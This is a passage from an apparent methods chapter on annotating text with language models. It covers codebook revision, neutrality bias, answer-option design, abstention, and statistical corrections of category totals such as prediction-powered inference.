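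The third step distinguishes four causes. The model may have broken a clear rule, the reference label may be wrong or inconsistent, the codebook's wording may be unclear, or the codebook may offer no basis for a decision, in which case experts have to settle what the category should mean. Researchers revise the codebook directly only when its wording is unclear, so that they don't rewrite definitions just to reproduce doubtful labels.

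"Other" was the weakest category in the codebook on political violence. Llama-3.3-70B correctly labelled 42% of the reports that belonged there and labelled another 30% "Assassination". The codebook defined "Other" mainly as whatever fitted nowhere else, and its entry on assassination covered any body found with signs of violence. Tai and Li specified that a report belongs in "Other" if it contains too little information about the attacker and the target, or if the event falls outside every other category. They also limited "Assassination" to reports indicating that someone had singled out the victim.

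On 1,045 new reports, F1 for "Other" rose from 0.429 to 0.535. The published rates imply that the model used the label about 95 times before the revisions and 98 times after, against a reference total of 100. The total was therefore nearly right before the revisions, and the improvement came from choosing the right reports more often. The revisions also affected categories that Tai and Li had not edited. F1 for riots rose from 0.725 to 0.771, but the share of government attacks on civilians that the model recognised fell from 33% to 26%.

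A revision that helps one model may not help another. The changes to "Other" and "Assassination" also helped Gemma-4-31B, but a revision of the summit codebook written to fix Gemma's errors raised Gemma's F1 for sharing credit by 0.044 and lowered Llama's by 0.029. Researchers therefore need to test a revised codebook on the model they will use.

The number of new texts needed to test a revision depends on how common the error is. Tai and Li estimate that a revision must correct the classification of about eight texts in a category before a test is likely to detect the improvement. If the error affects 8% of the category, the test needs about 100 texts from that category. The estimate assumes that the revision causes no new errors, so testing a description that might overcorrect requires a larger sample.

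Experts can use disagreement between models to find difficult cases before many reference labels exist. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had six models label 6,595 remarks by mathematics tutors, using an early codebook with 29 teaching moves and "None". They measured disagreement on each remark by the entropy of its six labels, scaled from 0 when all agree to 1 when all differ. An even split between two labels scores 0.39.

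Two education experts then helped to revise the codebook in three different ways. He and colleagues tested each result on 4,032 other remarks that the experts had labelled:

| Codebook | Accuracy | Time per expert |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | 53.4% | – |
| Revised by a language model alone | 53.1% | none |
| Experts edited the model's revisions | 52.0–53.7% | 0.9 hours |
| Experts answered questions about unclear rules | 55.2–60.5% | 3.0 hours |
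| Experts labelled disputed remarks and gave reasons | 64.9% | 2.8 hours |
| Experts' own final version | 57.8% | six months of part-time work |

A language model could not resolve the disputes without information about which side of a boundary the experts preferred. The experts' labels and reasons provided that information, and a model then turned them into rules. F1 rose most for the ten labels with the most disagreement, from 0.295 to 0.568.

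The three hours of work did not replace the six months, however, because the experts had finished their own codebook and labelled the test remarks before they took part, and their answers drew on what they had learned. The study also covers only one project with two experts, and its accuracy figures do not show whether the models used "None" too often.

Selecting cases by disagreement is particularly weak at detecting neutrality bias. If all six models label an opposing post "neutral", the disagreement score is 0 and no expert sees the post. To catch shared errors, researchers would also have to give experts a random sample of the posts that every model labeled neutral.

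## Changing the answer options and correcting the totals

Researchers can also reduce neutrality bias by removing "neutral" from the answer options or letting the model decline to answer. Researchers who need only totals can keep the model's labels and correct the counts using texts that people have coded.

### Removing the neutral option

Removing "neutral" or the midpoint takes away a safe default. For the lorry post, the probability of "against" rises from 0.38 to 0.72 and that of "for" from 0.15 to 0.28, so the answer changes from "neutral" to "against". But the model must now also assign a side to the post about the council's vote, which had 0.97 for "neutral". If the model had given that post 0.02 for "against" and 0.01 for "for", "against" would rise to 0.67, and this invented position would look almost as well supported as the real one in the lorry post.

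In the confusion matrix, the coders labelled 25 of the 100 bypass posts neutral. Without a neutral option, the model would get all 25 wrong, so its accuracy could not exceed 75%, compared with 80% with it. A forced choice therefore suits collections in which every text takes a side, such as the film reviews Anthropic used to test its sentiment prompt.

*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) shows how much a forced choice can change a result. Earlier work had used two-option questions to argue that GPT-4o values lives differently depending on nationality. The 2025 paper tested every pair of the same countries in both orders. GPT-4o chose the midpoint, "No preference", for every pair on a five-point scale, but its answers ranked some countries above others on a four-point scale without a midpoint. The four-point format may have produced the ranking, or the midpoint may have hidden a slight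 leaning.

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) found signs that many forced answers carry little information. They had 24 models compare 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, in pairs. When the options included "equal preference" and "depends", the models chose one of these in 48.2% to 100% of comparisons. Rankings that left out those answers better matched the models' forced choices in 3,000 moral dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. But when the dilemmas also offered the two extra options, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because they so often defaulted to those options.

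Forcing a model to choose a definite answer does not always distort the balance between those answers. In the social-bias tests of *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), adding "Skip" or "Prefer not to answer" rarely shifted a model's measured preference by more than 5 percentage points. *GYROval* (2026) reviews similar comparisons and finds that their results differ even in the direction of the effect.

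### Splitting "neutral"

Researchers can replace "neutral" with three options, "no position", "mixed" and "cannot tell", because a residual category tends to collect several kinds of text. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026), which rates the political stance of model responses, acknowledges this problem in its own scale. Its middle class covers balanced responses, refusals to commit and ambivalence.

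Splitting "neutral" into several options can also change the answer just by dividing its probability among them. In an earlier example, "against" had a probability of 0.35, while four readings of "neutral" had 0.15, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.15. If each reading becomes a separate option, "against" wins, although the four readings total 0.50 and the post is therefore more likely to be neutral than to oppose the road. A researcher with access to the probabilities can avoid this by adding up those of the neutral options before comparing the total with "for" and "against".

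A "cannot tell" option keeps unclear cases out of the substantive categories. Pramanik and colleagues gave their models no such option and told them to label unclear cases of hate speech and sarcasm "No". The models flagged 1.85% of comments as hateful, compared with 9.2% in the sample coded by people. A separate option would have shown how many of the "No" labels were unclear cases, if the models had used it. Models acting as judges rarely used such an option in *Let's Think in Two Steps*.

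*Prompt Candidates, then Distill* (2025) describes an alternative in which the model lists all possible labels when it is uncertain. An answer of "neutral or against" gives a human coder more information than "cannot tell", but someone still has to choose one label before counting the text.

### Asking in two steps

A two-step prompt has the model classify first whether the text expresses a position and then, if it does, which one. This addresses the split of probability between the two sides. For the lorry post, "against" and "for" add up to 0.53, more than the 0.41 for "neutral". If the probabilities stay the same under the new prompt, the model labels the post as taking a side and then as "against".

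Asking first whether a post takes a position, and then which one, can produce a worse guess than asking a single question. Suppose a post has probabilities of 0.45 for "neutral", 0.28 for "for" and 0.27 for "against". A single question gives "neutral", which has a 45% chance of being right. With two questions, the first finds a position, because "for" and "against" add up to 0.55, and the second gives "for", which has a 28% chance of being right. Errors also accumulate across the two steps. If a model recognises 90% of the posts that take a position, and picks the right side for 95% of those it recognises, it correctly labels only 85.5% of all posts that take a position.

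The wording of each step still matters. Under the prompt in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), the model decides whether a text discusses an issue, whether it takes a position and which side it supports. The output records the first answer separately, so researchers can tell off-topic texts from relevant ones without a position. However, the prompt also classes balanced and equally ambiguous texts as "neutral" and reserves "support" and "oppose" for explicit or strongly implied positions. A model that follows these rules may label much indirect opposition "neutral".

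*Political Narratives in the 2024 Moldovan Presidential Election* (2026) distinguishes more cases by recording "neutral" and "non-relevant" separately and allowing mixed sentiment. Its prompt instructs the model to check for a relevant mention of Russia, Europe or an associated candidate before classifying the sentiment. The model reached an F1 of 0.81, but this figure pools all the labels and does not show how well the model used "neutral".

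*Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) more directly compared asking a separate yes-or-no question for each label with asking for one answer covering all labels. With separate questions, F1 for "neutral" rose from 0.733 to 0.783 in a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model and from 0.821 to 0.848 in the 8-billion-parameter PLLuM. F1 for "positive" fell from 0.885 to 0.865 in Gemma and barely changed in PLLuM. The reference labels came from DeepSeek-V3, so the gains mean closer agreement with another model. Separate questions can also return "yes" for both "neutral" and "positive", and they multiply the number of requests.

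### A required listing step

The order in which a model writes its answer can also favour a default. Choo and Hong (2026), in *Modulating Multi-Label Tendency in Zero-Shot LLM Coding*, studied 1,441 comments about software that supports clinical decisions, sent in by users at 166 South Korean hospitals. Two models assigned each comment a main domain, such as technology or organisation, and an associated domain if a second one applied. If not, they answered "NONE", a residual category. The table shows how often they did so:

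| Prompt | Magistral Small | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.0% | 54.1% |
| Instruction to consider all domains first | 83.8% | 25.1% |
| Answer must start with a list of relevant domains | 39.9% | 0.6% |
| Required list, the instruction above and language cues | 19.1% | 0.0% |

Human annotators judged that between 16.7% and 41.3% of a sample of 150 comments concerned only one domain. Magistral's results with the list fall within that range, but Qwen's are far below it. Qwen added a second domain even to a comment that said only "XAI".

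Choo and Hong suggest that a model that has already written a main domain can easily complete the answer with "NONE", while a required list makes it evaluate the other domains first. This fits the finding in *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently* (2025) that models seem to predict labels one at a time. But the new format also removed "NONE" as a possible answer, because a program took the second item on the list as the associated domain. The prompt also required the model to include any domain with a relevance of at least 2 out of 10. Either change could have reduced the number of single-domain answers.

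The list may also have replaced one default with another. Judging by the published percentages, Magistral chose "organisation" as the associated domain for about 6% of comments with the instruction and language cues alone, and for 53% once the list was required. That increase accounts for three quarters of the fall in "NONE". Choo and Hong did not measure accuracy, so it is unclear how many of these labels were correct.

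### Letting the model abstain

With abstention, the model labels only the texts it is sure about and leaves those with weak evidence for people to code. Its performance has two measures, coverage (the share of texts it labels) and accuracy on those texts. *Large Language Models in the Task of Automatic Validation* (2025) multiplies the two to get an overall score, so a model that is accurate only because it rarely answers scores lower.

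Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, tested this approach on 18 tasks with 7,977 texts. They used Jev, the specialised decision model from the stance comparison, which returns a confidence score with each label. On the evaluation tasks, labels with a confidence of at least 0.9 covered a median of 37.6% of texts, and their median accuracy was 81.5%, below the 85% the researchers had predicted. In a project with 10,000 texts, these rates would leave about 6,200 texts for people to code and about 700 errors among the rest.

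Jev's confidence was useless on one task, judging empathy in peer-support conversations, where its confident labels were right 38.3% of the time, barely above the base rate of 37.1%. Passing uncertain texts to a general-purpose language model instead of people gave results as good as or better than using that model alone, at a quarter to half of the cost.

The services that Ibrahim and Zaki used did not return usable token probabilities for any of the 19 general-purpose models in the study. Asking a model to state its confidence is a weak substitute. Farr and colleagues scored several confidence measures by how well they placed errors among the least confident labels, on a scale where random ordering would score about 50. Stated confidence scored 55 to 56 on average, and the gap between the two highest log probabilities scored 64. In one stance task, Flan UL2 was 75.6% accurate, and the least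 confident fifth of its labels contained about half of its errors. If people coded that fifth perfectly, accuracy would rise to about 88%.

Disagreement between models can replace confidence scores, but it often identifies texts without a clear answer. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had 13 models and three human coders label 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. The models disagreed most on texts that the human coders also disagreed on. Nakamura and colleagues therefore question whether the human label should automatically be treated as correct. They propose reporting a range of results that allows for the remaining ambiguity.

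When a model abstains, leaving the uncoded texts out of the totals distorts the results if some groups or categories are harder to label, as happened with the voters' names. A model can also label an opposing post neutral with high confidence, in which case it won't abstain and no person will see the post.

### Correcting a total from known error rates

When a project needs only the share of texts in a category, a researcher can correct the count if the model's error rates are known. The hit rate is the share of the category's texts that the model labels correctly, or one minus the miss rate. The false-positive rate is the false alarm rate under another name. The model's count consists of hits and false positives:

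observed share = hit rate × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share)

Grouping the terms that contain the true share gives:

observed share = false-positive rate + (hit rate − false-positive rate) × true share

Subtracting the false-positive rate from both sides and dividing by the difference between the two rates gives:

true share = (observed share − false-positive rate) ÷ (hit rate − false-positive rate)

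Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *AuAu* (2026), an audit of authoritarian leanings in language models, uses it under the name "adjusted count".

Suppose a model labels 42% of posts "against", with a hit rate of 0.60 and a false-positive rate of 0.05. The corrected share is (0.42 − 0.05) ÷ (0.60 − 0.05) = 0.37 ÷ 0.55, or about 0.67. As a check, 1,000 posts would include about 673 opposing ones. The model would correctly label 404 of them "against" and mislabel 16 other posts the same way, which makes 420, or 42% of the total.

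The corrected share depends heavily on the error rates. It would be 82% if the hit rate were 0.50 and 57% if it were 0.70, and an estimate of the hit rate from 100 opposing posts is uncertain by about that much. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), once the calculation included the uncertainty in the error rates, the corrected difference between two conditions was no longer clearly different from zero.

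The formula fails when the model rarely uses a label. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated judge that reported no defects in one set of conversations, so there was nothing to correct. The formula also fails for very rare categories. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) calculates that if 0.1% of items belong to a category, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the flagged items wrong. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) avoids this problem by applying the correction only within a preselected group of police reports, where the category is far more common.

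The error rates must also be the same in the texts used to estimate them and in the full collection. The formula still works if the full collection has a different mix of categories, but not if its opposing posts are harder to recognise. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) estimated GPT-5.4's rates from 164 pairs of review comments, applied them to 65,704 pairs, and lists the assumption of constant rates as a limitation.

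Corrections can be large even with modern models. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) lowered its estimate of the share of 2,977 British police logs with evidence of substance misuse from 12.8% to 5.0% (95% interval 3.7% to 6.5%). In *AraCrypto-ML* (2026), a study of Arabic Facebook posts about cryptocurrency, the choice of coder mattered more than the correction. Correcting with the agreed labels raised the residual category "Other/Unclear" from 5.6% to 6.8%, while correcting with the first annotator's labels alone raised it to 13.1%, because that annotator had used the category for 144 posts, compared with 77 in the agreed labels.

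Other methods estimate each category's share from the label probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes adding up the probabilities, and also a method that adjusts them repeatedly. The second method averages the probabilities to estimate the shares, uses those shares as new priors to update every text's probabilities, and repeats both steps until the shares settle. *Quantifying Feature Importance for Online Content Moderation* (2025) found that simply counting a trained classifier's labels gave poor estimates of the shares.

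### Correcting a total from a random sample

Prediction-powered inference corrects a total without separate estimates of the hit rate and the false-positive rate. In the procedure Halterman and Keith describe for text classification, the model labels the whole collection and people label a random sample from it. Within the sample, the researcher subtracts the share of texts that people put in a category from the share that the model put there. The researcher then subtracts this difference from the model's share in the whole collection.

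Suppose the model labels 42% of 10,000 posts "against". In a random sample of 500, it labels 210 posts "against" and the coders label 336. The model's share in the sample is 25.2 points too low, and adding those points to the full total gives a corrected share of 67.2%. If the 500 posts are part of the 10,000, replacing only their model labels with the human ones would raise the total only from 42% to about 43.3%, because the errors in the other 9,500 labels would remain.

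The uncertainty of the result has two sources:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(variance of the model's labels ÷ size of the collection + variance of the differences ÷ size of the sample)

The second term usually dominates, so labelling more texts with the model soon stops helping. A more accurate model or more human labels would reduce that term. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for comparing the methods. The table uses them to calculate 95% margins of error, in percentage points, for 10,000 model labels and 500 human labels, with a true share of 67% and a false-positive rate of 0.05.

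| Method | Hit rate 0.60 | Hit rate 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±4.1 | ±4.1 |
| Formula with estimated error rates | ±6.9 | ±3.1 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±4.2 | ±2.7 |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | ±3.5 | ±2.5 |

With the weaker model, the error-rate formula is less precise than ignoring the model, and ordinary prediction-powered inference is no more precise than ignoring it. The tuned version gives the model's labels less weight when they are less informative. Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the error-rate formula in large samples, and in their simulations it was also less biased.

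However, the sample must be random. If the researcher had instead chosen equal numbers of supporting and opposing posts for the coded sample, the average difference would be only 17.5 points and the corrected share 59.5%. The error-rate formula could still use such a sample. The human labels must also be right, since no correction can fix errors caused by a faulty codebook. Halterman and Keith add that a label used to fine-tune the model cannot be used again for the correction.

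Design-based supervised learning relaxes the first requirement. Some texts can have a higher chance of selection than others, as long as the researcher knows each text's chance and none is zero. A researcher who suspects neutrality bias could have people code 10% of the posts labelled "neutral" and 2% of the rest. The method predicts each text's human label from the model's label and other information, then adjusts the prediction for the texts that people coded:

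adjusted value = prediction + (human label − prediction) ÷ chance of selection

If "against" counts as 1 and everything else as 0, an opposing post with a prediction of 0 and a 10% chance of selection gets an adjusted value of 10, because it represents itself and nine similar posts that nobody coded. The method corrects totals but not individual labels, since no post can have a label of 10. Prediction-powered inference has the same limit. In the bypass example, it shows that the model's total for "against" is about 2,520 posts too low, but not which posts are mislabelled.

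*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods on four datasets with labels from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3, Phi-4 and the older BERT. The researchers estimated how text features relate to a label, rather than how common the label is, and compared the results with those from expert labels for every text. Averaged over datasets, both methods had smaller errors than the expert sample alone, and design-based supervised learning usually had the smallest. But on a misinformation dataset, design-based supervised learning did worse than the expert sample alone at every sample size, for reasons the researchers could not identify. The tests started at 200 expert labels because the methods were unstable below that number.

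### Choosing a method

The choice depends on whether the project needs single labels or totals, whether label probabilities are available and how many texts people can code.

| Method | Corrects | Label probabilities | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice, split options, two steps or a listing step | Single labels | Not needed | A test sample to detect new errors |
| Abstention | Single labels | Useful; disagreement between models can replace them | All texts that the model leaves |
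| Adding up probabilities | Totals | Needed, and calibrated | A sample to check calibration |
| Error-rate formula | Totals | Not needed | Enough texts inside and outside the category |
| Prediction-powered inference | Totals and relationships with other variables | Not needed | A random sample |
| Design-based supervised learning | Totals and relationships with other variables | Not needed | A sample with known chances of selection |

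Dividing each label's probability by its probability for an empty text also changes the labels of individual texts. This method needs no human labels, but it can lower the score for neutral when neutral is the correct answer.

With a very small budget, the human labels may be more useful on their own. A random sample of 100 human-labelled posts would estimate the share of opposing posts in the bypass example to within about 9 percentage points. Halterman and Keith quote the stronger claim in *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) that 100 human labels outperform 100,000 uncorrected model labels. With several hundred human labels and an accurate model, a correction is worthwhile. In the example with a hit rate of 0.90, 500 human labels combined with the model's labels are as precise as about 1,200 human labels alone.

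A project that needs both totals and labels for individual posts can combine methods. For example, a researcher could use a two-step prompt and send uncertain posts to human coders, then have coders label a random sample of the remaining posts to correct the total for those posts. The researcher has to draw this sample after the last change to the prompt, because a new prompt changes the errors that the sample measures.
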